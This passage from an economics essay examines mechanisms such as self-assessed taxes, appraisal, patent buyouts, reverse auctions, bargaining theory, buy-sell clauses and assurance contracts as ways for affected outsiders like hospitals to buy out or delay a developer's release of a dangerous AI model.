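The largest recent trial of self-assessment that Weyl and Zhang knew of took place in Taiwan, following a proposal by Sun Yat-sen, the founder of the Republic of China. Unlike in Harberger's design, only the government could force a sale. Officials began applying the 1954 law in selected urban areas in 1956. In the early years they bought no land at its declared value because of what Taiwan Review's *Urban Land Reform* (1964) called "technical difficulties". Owners therefore faced a tax but little risk of losing their land.

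After a revision in 1964, if an owner declared a value 20 per cent or more below the official assessment, the government could either buy the land at the declared value or tax it at the assessed one. Officials published their assessments first and gave owners a month to respond. According to Taiwan Review, 64.44 per cent of the declarations were at 80 per cent of the assessment, 34.55 per cent matched it, and only 0.87 per cent were higher. Almost all owners had copied the official figure or taken the largest discount that officials would accept without asking for a revision, so the declarations gave the government very little new information.

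In *Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation*, the legal scholar Chang (2012) examined data from 1954 to 1977. He found that most landowners declared less than market value, mainly because the chance that the government would take their land was much lower than the tax rate. The owners behaved as the theory predicts when *t* > *q*(*v*), but the result also shows that the method can badly misprice property when the threat of a purchase is weak.

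A buyout right for AI could have the same weakness as in Taiwan if the people at risk cannot raise money. Developers would learn that purchases are rare and declare low prices to save tax. Those low prices might then attract buyers and lead developers to raise them again. This could not happen in Taiwan because the government was the only possible buyer. With AI, it would depend on someone having the money ready when a developer sets a low price on a dangerous release.

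Laboratory results are more encouraging. DeSantis and McCarter tested two taxes on sellers whose land a property developer needed for a single project. In one version, sellers declared the price on which they were taxed, and the developer could buy at that price. In the other, sellers could refuse an offer, but the refused amount became their new taxable value. Both taxes increased the number of completed projects by more than 50 per cent. The tax on declared prices raised the total gains from trade by 124 per cent. The tax on refused offers raised them by 22.1 per cent, an increase that could have been due to chance. But the experiment had one buyer and several sellers, while a contested release usually has one seller and several buyers.

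### Appraisal by a court or expert

An appraiser would estimate the developer's loss from its forecasts, its costs and the performance of its earlier models. The loss is smaller than the new model's total profit, since the developer can usually keep selling its old one. The appraiser would also have to work fast to set *P* in advance. If the developer gives 30 days' notice and buyers must commit their money a week before the launch, the appraisal and the fundraising must both be finished within 23 days.

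The case for appraisal rests on Kaplow and Shavell's point that even a rough price lets buyers act on what they know. Suppose a release is equally likely to be worth $20 million or $60 million to the developer, and the appraiser, who cannot tell which, sets the price at $40 million. Leaving users aside, hospitals that expect $50 million of harm will pay to stop the release. That is a mistake if the release is worth $60 million, but the average gain is $10 million. Hospitals that expect $30 million of harm will let it go ahead, which is also right on average.

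A fair estimate may also help the two sides bargain. Posner and Weyl cited the economists Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston, who showed that parties can settle more efficiently when each expects a valuation that is accurate on average. A developer that knows its release is worth $60 million could pay the hospitals not to use their right at $40 million.

Biased estimates undo this advantage. At a price of $25 million, the hospitals that expect $30 million of harm would also buy, and the purchase would lose $10 million on average. Posner and Weyl noted that bias can arise when both parties have information the court lacks. Here the developer knows its customers and its next product and supplies the forecasts, so it can easily inflate them. An appraiser who distrusts every forecast may overcorrect and set the price too low.

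Land appraisal has a mixed record at best. Writing about land taken by eminent domain in *"Big data" and takings compensation in Taiwan*, on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Chang called the valuations he had studied in New York City "very whacky" and reported systematic underpayment in Taiwan. He recommended statistical models that estimate a property's value from its features and the prices of similar properties. By then, Taiwan had published data on millions of sales, but no comparable record exists for AI releases.

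An appraiser also has to know which loss to measure. When the government takes land, American courts normally award the owner its market price. According to another post on The Volokh Conspiracy, critics consider this too little, because owners who have not sold often value their land above that price. Some economists consider it too much, because an owner who expects full compensation has little reason to avoid investing in land that the government is likely to take. The economists' concern matters more for AI, because a developer sure of full compensation could spend heavily on a model that outsiders were likely to stop, knowing that the buyers would bear the loss.

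### Patent buyouts and the problem of a real sale

In *Patent Buyouts* (1998), the economist Michael Kremer proposed that a government auction a patent to find out what private firms would pay for it. The government would then offer the inventor that amount multiplied by a fixed markup, and the inventor could refuse. It would let everyone use most of the inventions it bought, but would pick a few patents at random and sell them to the highest bidder.

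Those few sales give bidders a reason to bid honestly. If the winner never received a patent, bidders would never have to pay, so their bids would not be evidence of what the patent was worth to them. If the winner instead has a chance *r* of receiving the patent and having to pay for it, its expected gain is *r* times what it would gain in an ordinary auction, so the best bid is the same as in an ordinary auction. But a small *r* weakens the incentive to study the patent carefully. If *r* is 5 per cent, a firm that spends $1 million on research must expect to gain $20 million from owning the patent to break even. Kremer thought the biggest weakness might be collusion, because inventors could bribe bidders to inflate their bids.

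Governments have bought out inventions before, though without such auctions. In 1839 France bought Louis Daguerre's photographic process for pensions of 6,000 francs a year for him and 4,000 for his partner. Daguerre had earlier failed to find a single buyer at 200,000 francs. South Carolina bought the rights to Eli Whitney's cotton gin in 1802 for $50,000. A year later it suspended payment, sued to recover what it had paid and had Whitney arrested, although the legislature reversed course in 1804. Because of this risk of non-payment, a developer forced to sell to a public body would have good reason to ask for the money to be held in escrow.

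Kremer's design suits a contested release poorly because of its random sales to bidders. Selling a dangerous model to a bidder would let it reach the public after all, possibly through a less careful company, whereas selling a patent does only the ordinary damage of a monopoly. In the hospital case, stopping the release gains $60 million, so selling one model in 20 would forfeit $3 million per case on average. That might be an acceptable cost for accurate prices. With an expected harm of $100 billion, the same lottery would cost about $5 billion per case, and nobody could recall the weights once they had spread.

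The government could exempt the most dangerous models, but once bidders knew which ones were exempt, they could again bid anything on them at no cost. It could sell the winner a share of the profits and leave the weights with the developer, which would reduce the risk of copying, but the model would still have to be released to earn any profits. A limited sale is more plausible. The winner might receive the right to sell approved security firms access for 90 days, although the bids would then reflect the value of that small market, not of a full release. Rival developers are the most likely bidders for anything broader, and they might pay extra to study the weights, which would push the price above *v*.

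So a government could sell a model whose harm was moderate and reversible, but it could not responsibly put the worst models into the draw. Hemel (2019), in *Audits, Markets, and Patents*, recommended a mix of audits and market tests for patent buyouts. He expected the mix to work best when private firms can judge value more efficiently than officials and the main danger is overvaluation. Both conditions seem to hold for AI developers, but a market test still requires a model that is safe to sell. Kremer mentioned a precedent that avoids this problem, the US Patent Compensation Board, which pays the developers of atomic-energy inventions with military value. For technology of that kind, a board's appraisal may be the only safe way to set a price.

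### Germany's auctions to close coal plants

In a reverse auction, sellers compete by asking for less. Germany used this method from 2020 to close hard-coal plants and small plants burning lignite, a soft brown coal. Operators submitted sealed bids stating the compensation they wanted, and the federal grid agency chose the best bids. INET Oxford's *Coal phase out auctions are a transparent and cost-effective way to reduce* noted that the maximum payment fell over time, which encouraged operators to bid early.

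In the first round, the average successful bid was €66,259 per megawatt of capacity, well below the maximum of €165,000, according to Frontier Economics' *Modern coal plants are top of the list to be shut down*. The energy economists Silvana Tiedemann and Finn Müller-Hansen calculated that the first five rounds closed 10 gigawatts, more than 40 per cent of the capacity in question, for about €700 million, or roughly €70,000 per megawatt. Hertie School's *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros* (2023) described this as cheaper than negotiating with each company. *The economics of coal phaseouts* explains that owners in private negotiations can exploit what only they know about their costs and obtain too much, whereas competition can reveal the true cost of closing.

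The auctions did less well at choosing which plants to close. The agency ranked bids by the compensation requested per tonne of carbon dioxide. In a made-up example, the owner of a modern plant that emits 3 million tonnes a year asks for €60 million, or €20 per tonne. The owner of an old plant asks for €30 million, but the plant runs so seldom that it emits only 1 million tonnes, so the bid works out at €30 per tonne. The modern plant's bid wins, although that plant emits less carbon dioxide per unit of electricity. Frontier Economics' *Result of the first German coal phase-out auction are in* attributes the early closure of modern plants to this ranking method. The consultancy was not a neutral observer, because it had advised the energy industry's association and had warned about the design beforehand. However, Tiedemann and Müller-Hansen also found that newer plants were closing while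 older ones stayed open. As a result, when Germany had to burn more coal during the 2022 energy crisis, the remaining plants were 2 per cent more carbon-intensive.

Later rounds attracted too few bids. Frontier Economics' *How not to auction the phase out of coal* attributed this to rising electricity prices, which made plants more valuable to their owners while the maximum payment kept falling. The agency held seven rounds covering about 10.7 gigawatts. It then switched to ordering plants to close by age, without compensation, Clean Energy Wire reported.

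That final step probably helps explain the low bids. An owner that refused to bid could expect to close later without compensation, so it needed payment only for closing early. A developer free to release its model faces no such deadline and would ask for closer to the full *v*. An auction also needs competing bidders, but if hospitals want to stop one particular release, its developer is the only bidder and can ask for the maximum. The think tank Agora Energiewende concluded that these auctions are "not a universal solution" even for coal.

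The method suits a fund that wants to delay some of several similar releases and does not mind which. Suppose five developers each plan to launch a model that can find security flaws. The fund could pay for as many 90-day delays as its budget allowed, starting with the cheapest per unit of harm avoided. The choice of measure would matter as much as it did for coal. Ranking bids by total harm could favour delaying a careful developer's popular model over a reckless developer's obscure one, because more people would use it. If those users then moved to the reckless developer's model, the delay could increase the harm.

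### What a price equal to *v* leaves out

Even a perfect measure of *v* would leave out the benefit to users, as it does in the hospital case. The gap is widest for a model that earns its developer almost nothing. Suppose a developer gives medical researchers a free model and values the publicity at $2 million. The researchers gain $300 million, and the expected harm to others is $50 million. Outsiders could pay $2 million to stop the release, which would destroy $252 million of net value.

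Kremer's markup comes closest to a remedy. Inventions benefit people other than their inventors, and Kremer cautiously assumed that a patent's social value averages twice its private value. For new drugs, he calculated a ratio of 2.7. In the hospital case, these ratios would raise the price from $40 million to $80 million or $108 million, still less than the $140 million that the release is worth to the developer and the software firms together. The free medical model would need a markup of 151, so no average ratio can suit both cases.

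Under self-assessment, users could correct the price by paying the developer to name a higher one. At a tax rate of 10 per cent, raising the price from $40 million to $140 million would add $10 million in tax. The software firms could cover that tax and require the developer to pass on to them anything above $40 million if the hospitals bought. But the firms would first have to agree on how to split the tax, so they would face the same free-rider problem as the hospitals.

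The price also does not reflect *h*. Two models with the same expected profit cost the same to stop, even if one is harmless and the other could disable a hospital system. The tax on a self-assessed price does not reflect *h* either, since it depends only on the price and the rate. A developer paid exactly *v* is equally well off whether it releases the model or outsiders stop it, so it gains nothing by making the model safer to avoid a buyout. It would need some other reason to do so, such as liability for the harm.

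## Bargaining and auctions when the price is not set

Without a set price, outsiders can stop a release only through a deal that the developer accepts. Coase's bargaining argument assumes perfect knowledge, but the developer can only guess at the outsiders' estimate of *h*, and the outsiders can only guess at *v*. This uncertainty alone is enough to prevent some worthwhile deals, even between one buyer and one seller with no transaction costs.

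### One developer and one outsider

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can bring about every worthwhile trade between two such parties without money from outside. The result holds under four conditions:

- Each side knows only its own value, and that value gives no clue to the other side's.
- Each value can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the ranges overlap, so either side might have the higher value.
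- An extra dollar matters equally to each side however the deal turns out.
- Both sides may walk away, and each will misstate its value if that pays.

Suppose that *v* and *h* can each be anything from zero to $100 million, with every figure equally likely, and leave users aside. If outsiders stopped the release whenever *h* was larger than *v*, the average gain would be $16.7 million. But the developer will exaggerate its value to raise the price, and the outsiders will understate the harm to lower it. To prevent this, the procedure has to leave each side enough of the gain that it can't do better by lying. In this example, each side would need $16.7 million on average, so together they would need $33.3 million, twice the gain that the deals create.

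Giving up the least valuable deals closes the gap. Measure values as fractions of $100 million, and suppose that a deal happens only if *h* exceeds *v* by at least *k*. Once both sides have received enough to keep them honest, the money left over is on average

(1 − *k*)²(4*k* − 1)/6.

This is negative whenever *k* is less than 1/4. The best feasible procedure therefore stops the release only when the harm exceeds the profit by at least $25 million. A gap of size *d* between the two values has a relative likelihood of 1 − *d*. The average gain is therefore the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or $14.1 million. The procedure achieves 84 per cent of the possible gain, although 7 in every 16 worthwhile deals fail.

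Sealed bids can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. Suppose the developer submits an asking price and the outsider submits an offer, and they trade at the midpoint if the offer is at least as high as the asking price. In one equilibrium, the developer asks for $25 million plus two-thirds of *v*, and the outsider offers $8.3 million plus two-thirds of *h*. If *v* is $40 million and *h* is $60 million, the developer asks for $51.7 million and the outsider offers $48.3 million, so there is no deal and the release goes ahead, even though both would have gained from any price between $40 million and $60 million.

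In the same example, a buyout right at a set price of $50 million would gain $12.5 million on average, nearly as much as the best possible bargaining. Both let some harmful releases through, but the buyout right also stops some releases worth more than the harm they do. A fixed price that either side may refuse would also gain $12.5 million. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee 2007) showed that private information reduces the possible gains by at most half if the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

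The theorem does not apply to every contested release. If everyone agrees that a release would earn at most $100 million and do at least $1 billion of expected harm, any price in between suits both sides, and the obstacle would be raising the money. Earnings and harm may also rise together, because a model that is better at finding security flaws may earn more and endanger more hospitals. According to the textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, the failure occurs whatever the two separate distributions look like, but Preston McAfee and Philip Reny showed that it matters how information is distributed between the parties.

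### What a subsidy would change

A third-party funder could make every worthwhile deal happen. It would charge the outsider the value *v* the developer reports, pay the developer the harm *h* the outsider reports, and cover the difference. Neither side could gain by lying, because its report would affect whether a deal happened but not the price it paid or received. With *v* at $40 million and *h* at $60 million, the outsider would pay $40 million, the developer would receive $60 million, and the funder would add $20 million.

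The subsidy would average $16.7 million over all cases, as much as the whole gain from the deals. A government could recover it by charging each side a flat $8.3 million, but only if it could make both take part. A developer whose release was worth $95 million would refuse to pay the fee because it would rarely receive anything from the scheme.

The developer and the outsider could also collude to cheat the funder. If the developer reported a value of zero and the outsider reported $100 million of harm, the funder would pay $100 million to stop a release that might be worthless and harmless. A public body that subsidized bargaining would therefore need to verify the harm independently.

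### Collecting money for not selling

A developer that faces several outsiders may be able to charge much more than its lost profit. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) starts from the case of Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. By one estimate, they would cost more than $5 billion a year to maintain. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that Ukraine would sell weapons or nuclear material to someone else. Ukraine agreed to disarm. In 1994 the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid, $350 million towards dismantling and a further $200 million, and Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of debt.

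In their model, one seller owns a single object. Each buyer values owning it and suffers a loss if someone else gets it, and the loss can depend on who that is. Everyone knows these values and losses. The seller cannot force the object on anyone or charge a buyer who refuses to take part, but that buyer still suffers a loss if a rival gets the object.

Suppose there are two buyers. Each values the object at 10 and loses 30 if the other gets it. In an ordinary auction, either would pay up to 40 (10 for the object and 30 to keep it from the other), so the seller earns 40. But the seller can earn 60 by promising to keep the object if both buyers pay 30 each, and to sell it to the other if one refuses. The table leaves out the tiny discounts that make each buyer strictly prefer to take part.

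| Buyers who take part | Who gets the object | Payments | Seller's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Nobody | 30 from each | 60 |
| Only one | The one who takes part | 10 from that buyer | 10 |
| Neither | Nobody | None | 0 |

If the first buyer takes part, the second can pay just under 30 or lose 30. If the first stays away, the second can get an object worth 10 for slightly less than 10. Taking part is better in both cases, so both pay. Each ends up about 30 worse off than if the seller had nothing to sell.

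Jehiel and colleagues proved that no other voluntary procedure would earn the seller more. The seller's maximum income is the sum of the buyers' worst possible losses, plus a bonus if some buyer's value exceeds the total loss that its ownership would cause the others. Here the worst losses add up to 60, and there is no bonus because a sale would create a value of 10 and a loss of 30. The three parties are also best off in total if the seller keeps the object, so the procedure is economically efficient even though it works like extortion.

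Private information makes the outcome less efficient but does not reduce the seller's leverage. In one example, two buyers each value an object at between 0 and 1, and each would lose between 0 and 1 if the other owned it. All amounts in these ranges are equally likely, and each buyer knows only its own value and the loss it would impose on the other. With the best procedure, the seller earns 1.11 on average, compared with 0.42 if neither buyer feared a loss from the other's ownership. It sells only to a buyer whose value is at least 0.75, and any buyer with a lower value pays 0.375 and receives nothing.

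A seller cannot tell from a buyer's willingness to pay how much damage the buyer would do to others. The seller can act only on the average damage, so it may sell to an unusually dangerous buyer who values the object highly. An auction for exclusive rights to an AI model would have the same problem, because the winning bid would reflect expected profit and not how carefully the bidder would use the model.

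Jehiel and colleagues claimed only that their result added an economic element to Ukraine's strategy. The payments fit their model, but they also fit a simpler account in which two rich countries paid to remove a danger.

### A developer that threatens to release

A developer could use the same logic. Suppose a release would earn it $10 million and cause $30 million of expected harm to each of two groups, one of hospitals and one of banks. The developer announces that it will release the model unless each group pays it $29 million, and that it will refund any payment if either refuses. If each group expects the other to pay, it will pay too, because refusing would lead to a release that costs it $30 million. The developer then collects $58 million for forgoing a release that would have earned it $10 million.

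If instead each group expects the other to refuse, both may refuse, because neither group's payment alone can stop the release. In the weapons example, the seller prevents mutual refusal by offering a lone participant the object at a slight discount. That offer would not tempt hospitals or banks, but a small cash reward for agreeing might.

The larger weakness is that the developer may not want to carry out its threat. Suppose the hospitals agree to pay and the banks refuse. The developer could release the model for $10 million, or drop its condition and take $29 million from the hospitals, which it would prefer. Once the banks realize this, they have good reason to refuse and let the hospitals pay. The hospitals can reason the same way about the banks. The developer might still get up to $30 million from whichever group gave in first, but it could no longer count on $58 million.

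The threat is more believable when the release is more profitable. If releasing the model would earn the developer $40 million, neither group alone would pay enough to stop it, so a refusal by either would lead to a release. A developer with a less profitable model could make its threat believable by promising its first customers $20 million if it fails to deliver. A single payment of $29 million would then leave it with $9 million, less than it would earn by releasing, so it would insist on both payments.

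The developer also has to convince outsiders that it won't demand more money after they pay. Ukraine could do this by destroying its missiles, but a developer that keeps the weights can make a second demand. Outsiders who expect one will offer less in response to the first.

Jehiel and colleagues assumed that the seller could commit fully to any procedure it announced. Without that power, they expected the outcome to be even further from the social optimum, because the seller's income depends on threats it may later not want to carry out. Their result is therefore an upper limit on what a developer could collect, rather than a prediction.

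A buyout right would remove much of this leverage. At a set price of $10 million, either group could stop the release alone, whatever the developer had threatened. The developer could still gain by building a model to be paid not to release it, but it could not charge each group the most that group would pay to prevent the release.

### When outsiders prefer to stay away

Even at $10 million, the hospitals and the banks would each rather the other paid. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996), in *Strategic nonparticipation*, analysed the same conflict among firms bidding for a patent. Suppose the patent is worth 20 to one inefficient firm and nothing to its two competitors, each of which would lose 30 if that firm got it. Either competitor would pay slightly more than 20 to keep the patent out of use. If all three firms take part in the auction, one competitor wins and pays, but it would have done better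 to stay away, because the other would then have bought the patent. Jehiel and Moldovanu proved that such cases have no equilibrium in which all three bid.

They thought this might explain why firms sometimes buy patents and leave them unused. A buyout right would work similarly, since the buyers would pay for a model they do not intend to use.

Staying away helps only if the others can see it and know that it is final. A firm can achieve this by letting a deposit deadline pass, and the hospitals could do so by choosing not to register as buyers, leaving the decision to the banks. If neither group can observe the other, both may stay away. Suppose the price is $10 million, each group would lose $30 million from the release, and they split the bill if both commit. In one equilibrium, each commits with 80 per cent probability, so both stay away and the release goes ahead in one case in 25,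 even though either group would gain by paying the whole price.

A bidder may also withdraw to change who wins. The French food company BSN and Italy's Agnelli group fought for control of the mineral-water firm Perrier. BSN then backed a bid by Nestlé, a powerful rival, and sold Nestlé its minority holding. In Jehiel and Moldovanu's interpretation, BSN withdrew because it expected to lose and feared an Agnelli win more than a Nestlé win.

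Agreements among the buyers may not last either. Jehiel and Moldovanu showed that, even with side payments, some group can always gain by abandoning an agreement unless one buyer's value outweighs the losses its purchase would cause the others. In the example with values of 10 and losses of 30, suppose both buyers agree not to buy. The seller can then offer one of them the object for 5, which benefits the seller and that buyer but causes the other buyer a loss of 30. If the buyers instead agree to pay the seller to keep the object, they can save money by paying each other a smaller sum not to buy it.

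Those results assume the seller needs a willing buyer. A developer can release a model to the public without the consent of any hospital or bank, so a pact among hospitals and banks to refuse its demands would not protect them. They would need the developer, or all its customers, to agree.

### Offers to many outsiders

*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) studies one party that makes offers to many others whose deals affect each other. If the offers are public and separate, too little trade takes place when other people's deals help those who refuse, and too much when those deals harm them. This result assumes that the total gain depends only on the total amount traded and that everyone trades in the same units. If a developer sold days of delay to several hospital groups, each group would benefit from the days the others bought, so the developer would sell fewer days than would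 be worthwhile.

When offers are private, a seller can also gain by selling more to later buyers at the expense of earlier ones. Segal described a supplier that sells an input to two competing firms whose joint profit is highest if they buy half a unit in total. Once the first firm has bought a quarter of a unit, the supplier and the second firm do best by trading three-eighths instead of the remaining quarter, which lowers the price that the first firm can charge. A developer that sells early access to a few security firms has the same temptation to add customers later. A public list of permitted users would help the first buyers hold the developer to a promise to limit access.

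Segal found that if the developer can make one offer that depends on everyone's answer, it can reach the efficient outcome and keep most of the gain by threatening anyone who refuses with the worst possible result. When deals help those who stay out, the worst result is that nobody gets a deal, so the developer makes every deal depend on everybody accepting. This is the threat to release unless both the hospitals and the banks pay, extended to any number of outsiders.

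Requiring every outsider to pay works badly for a large group, because some people will fail to answer for ordinary reasons, such as a lost message. If each outsider has a 1 per cent chance of failing to respond, the chance that all of them accept is 37 per cent for 100 outsiders and about 0.004 per cent for 1,000. A developer that insisted on unanimity from a group of that size would almost always have to release. If it tolerated a few missing payments, each outsider could refuse to pay and expect no consequences. Segal proved that when the group grows faster than the chance of a lost reply shrinks, each person's answer eventually stops mattering. A developer is therefore more likely to extract large sums from a few organized groups than from thousands of separate hospitals, whose main difficulty would be free riding.

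### Buy-sell clauses

Co-owners of a business often agree in advance on a way to separate without an outside valuation. Under a buy-sell clause, also called a Texas shootout, one owner names a price, and the other must either buy the first owner's share or sell its own at that price. If the two own equal shares, the owner who names the price risks having to buy at it if it is too high or sell at it if it is too low. The American judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that this risk "keeps the first mover honest".

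Owners seldom use these clauses. *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2009) cited a survey by a trade association for property investment trusts. All 33 respondents had such clauses in their agreements, and 82 per cent said the clauses were rarely or never used. The survey did not establish whether owners avoided the clauses or had no occasion to use them.

Brooks and colleagues explained why an owner might avoid naming a single price at which the other owner can choose to buy or sell. Suppose a business is worth nothing while two equal partners share it and $2 once either owns it alone. If the first partner has to name a single price, the best it can do is $1, which splits the gain equally. If it can instead make a final offer to buy the other's share, it can offer a penny and keep almost all of the $2.

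In this model, only one partner knows what the business is worth, and a coin toss decides who makes the only offer. The uninformed partner never chooses a buy-sell offer, and the informed partner chooses one only when the business has a middling value and the gain from separating is small. In all other cases, the partner making the offer prefers an ordinary offer to buy or to sell, and some worthwhile separations fail.

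An experiment tested these predictions on volunteers, who could offer to buy, offer to sell or make a buy-sell offer. To keep the calculations simple, the business had one of two possible values. Either both partners knew the value, only the partner receiving the offer knew it, or only the partner making the offer knew it. The volunteers largely avoided buy-sell offers, and some deals that would have benefited both sides broke down. Breakdowns were less common when both partners knew the value, but they still occurred. The results support the view that people avoid buy-sell offers, despite their fairness, when they hope to gain more from an ordinary offer, at least when they can make only one offer.

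The Danish brewer Carlsberg may be an example from outside the laboratory. It shared a Russian joint venture with Scottish & Newcastle under an agreement with a buy-sell clause. Instead of using the clause, Carlsberg joined Heineken in a bid for all of Scottish & Newcastle. The venture's chairman accused Carlsberg of trying to get the business "on the cheap", and Scottish & Newcastle took legal action before accepting the bid in April 2008.

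Someone may therefore have to make the owners use the procedure and decide who names the price. Landeo and Spier's *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships* (2013) found, in theory and in experiments, that leaving open who names the price led to unequal and inefficient outcomes. Bauch and Riedel's *The Texas shoot-out under Knightian uncertainty* (2024) found that equal owners who dislike unknown odds would both rather choose whether to buy or sell than name the price. A court can order one owner to make the buy-sell offer, as the Delaware Court of Chancery did when two owners were deadlocked in the *Fulk* case, according to the law blog New York Business Divorce.

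A court may also enforce a clause against an owner who ignores it. In *Crain v. Northern* (Business Court of Texas, 2026), two men each owned half of three property companies. On August 16, 2024, William Northern offered Michael Crain $1 million for his half of one company, $35,000 for the second, and $22,000 plus half the cash on hand for the third. Crain had 30 days to sell at those prices or buy Northern's halves at the same valuation, and the agreements treated silence as a decision to sell.

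Crain did not answer in time. He later missed a mediation session, left Northern's cheques uncashed and sued, alleging among other things that Northern had wrongly acquired a country club for himself. He also argued that the price should have included that project. On January 29, 2026, the court ordered him to transfer his shares at Northern's prices, effective December 19, 2024, and to pay $25,772.50 in legal fees. It did not decide whether the country club deal had breached the agreements.

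The decision is good evidence that a court will enforce a forced sale with a fixed deadline when both sides have agreed to one. Crain never used his option to buy, so the case provides no evidence that the clause would produce a fair price.

### Why the clause suits co-owners better

A buy-sell clause works best when either owner could sensibly run the business. Landeo and Spier (2013) argued that the owners may know more about a small company's value than its accounts show. Each can then judge whether a price is too high or too low, and buy or sell accordingly.

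The hospitals have no share in the model to sell and no wish to run it. If the developer names a price of $150 million for a release worth $40 million to it, a co-owner could make it overpay by selling at that price. The hospitals can only pay the $150 million or face $200 million of harm. Because the developer knows it will never have to buy, it can ask for more than the release is worth to it, as any seller can.

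The clause could also let the hospitals accept the named price as compensation and allow the release. At $150 million, they would take the money and still bear $50 million in uncompensated harm, while the developer would lose $110 million. If the developer knew that the harm was $200 million, it would name slightly less than $100 million, and the hospitals would pay to stop the release. Stopping it is the right outcome, leaving users aside. But this version treats the hospitals as if they already owned half of the decision to release. It would also encourage people who faced little or no harm to claim the same right in the hope of compensation.

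The procedure fails if the hospitals are short of money. Suppose they can raise only $10 million. The developer can name a price of $11 million, knowing they cannot pay it. The hospitals then have to accept $11 million as compensation for $200 million of harm, and the developer keeps $29 million of its profit.

The clause would fit a model owned jointly by two developers who disagreed about whether to release it. Both could value the model and use it, and either might have the money to buy the other out. But the price would reflect only what the model was worth to the two owners. If the harm fell on hospitals outside the agreement, the owner who wanted to release the model might well buy the other's share and do so.

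## Raising the money from many outsiders

A set price stops the developer from holding out for more, but the outsiders still have to raise the money. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each expect to lose $3 million from a release, and the buyout price is $1 billion. The buyout would prevent $3 billion of harm. If the hospitals split the price equally, each would pay $1 million and end up $2 million better off, but each would still prefer that the others paid.

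Suppose the organizers expect some refusals, so they ask each hospital for $1.25 million and need only 800 to pay. They keep the money even if fewer than 800 pay. The table shows what one hospital gains, in millions of dollars, compared with paying nothing and letting the release go ahead.

| | 800 or more others pay | Exactly 799 others pay | Fewer than 799 others pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pays** | 1.75 | 1.75 | −1.25 |
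| **Does not pay** | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Paying helps the hospital only in the case shown in the middle column. That case is most likely when each of the others pays with 80 per cent probability, and even then its chance is only about 3 per cent. A payment of $1.25 million then brings an average benefit of about $95,000.

The outer columns show two different problems, which Tabarrok (1998) separated in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*. In the left column the hospital is free riding, while in the right column it has nobody to free ride on and doesn't want to waste its money on a fund that will fail. Even people who would never knowingly free ride may refuse to pay if they doubt that the others will.

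### Why large groups do worse

Free riding gets worse as the group grows. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied a yes-or-no decision that everyone must agree to, where each person privately knows what a yes is worth to them. They proved that if these values are independent of one another, under very mild conditions the chance of agreeing to a worthwhile yes falls towards zero as the number of people increases.

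In the hospital example, suppose each hospital's expected loss could be anything from zero to $6 million, and only that hospital knows the figure. With 1,000 hospitals, the total will almost certainly be close to $3 billion, three times the price. But if the purchase is nearly certain to happen, no single hospital's answer has much effect on whether it happens. A hospital that expects to lose $5 million can claim to expect no loss, pay nothing and still be safe. A voluntary fund therefore can't charge that hospital much more than one with nothing at stake, which would refuse to pay.

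A compulsory levy avoids the problem because nobody can refuse it. This supports Calabresi and Melamed's expectation that rule four would come mostly from political bodies, which can tax. The result may also be less severe if the losses are not independent. Hospitals that run the same old software face similar dangers, so an organizer could check one hospital's claim against the others'. A group may also contain one member with enough at stake to act alone, as Del Webb had at Sun City. An insurer covering the losses of 400 of these hospitals would expect to lose $1.2 billion, so it would gain by paying the whole price.

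### Pledges with refunds

The simplest remedy is to return the money if the fund falls short. Organizers announce a target, called the provision point, and a deadline, and collect the pledges only if the total reaches the target in time. *Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects* (2016) describes this as the basic method for funding local projects through civic crowdfunding sites such as Spacehive.

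A refund removes the loss in the table's right-hand column but leaves the left-hand column unchanged. In the example, the hospital now pays only if the fund succeeds, so its average cost falls from $1.25 million to about $650,000, which is still far more than the $95,000 benefit.

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, reached a more hopeful result. They considered a group deciding whether to pay for a streetlight, and assumed that everyone knows what it is worth to everyone else. If the pledges add up to exactly the cost, and nobody has pledged more than the light is worth to them, nobody wants to change their pledge, because cutting it by a dollar would lose the light and raising it would gain nothing.

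But failure can be just as stable. In one of their examples, two people each value the light at 0.6 of its cost. If both pledge nothing, neither can gain by pledging, because either would have to pay the full cost alone. Bagnoli and Lipman ruled out this outcome by assuming that nobody pledges more than the light is worth to them, even by mistake. Each person then knows that the other will pledge less than 0.6, so a pledge of 0.4 or less can never be enough. Pledging more than that costs nothing if the effort fails, and it might get the light paid for. They proved that, under this assumption, a group of any size always pays for a light worth more than its cost.

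The proof is of little practical help to 1,000 hospitals. If nobody has pledged and no hospital will offer more than $3 million, one hospital's pledge can complete the purchase only if at least 333 others happen to pledge too. A hospital has no reason to go first unless it thinks that could really happen. Bagnoli and Lipman also acknowledged that complete information was a very strong assumption. Without it, people may pledge too little because they weigh the money they could save against the chance of losing the project.

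Bagnoli and Lipman's work also suggests how to buy a long delay. Suppose two hospital groups each value the first 45 days at $10 million and the next 45 at $7 million, while the developer charges $10 million for the first period and $13 million for the second. Both periods are worth buying. But if the groups pay $23 million into a single fund, one of them must contribute at least $11.5 million. That group could cut its pledge by $10 million, lose only the second period, and be $3 million better off. Their remedy is to collect the money in rounds, so that the groups secure the first period before they pledge towards the second. If the second round falls short, they lose the entire second period, and neither can save more than that period is worth by cutting its pledge.

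### Paying people when the fund fails

Tabarrok proposed a stronger inducement, which he called a dominant assurance contract. A sponsor promises a bonus to everyone who pledged if too few people join. Suppose a foundation asks all 1,000 hospitals for $1 million each, and the deal goes ahead only if every hospital accepts. If any hospital refuses, each hospital that accepted gets $10,000.

A hospital that refuses gains nothing. One that accepts gains $2 million if the others also accept, and $10,000 if any of them refuses. Accepting is better in both cases, so hospitals' doubts about each other no longer cause the plan to fail. If every hospital reasons this way, they all accept and the foundation never pays a bonus.

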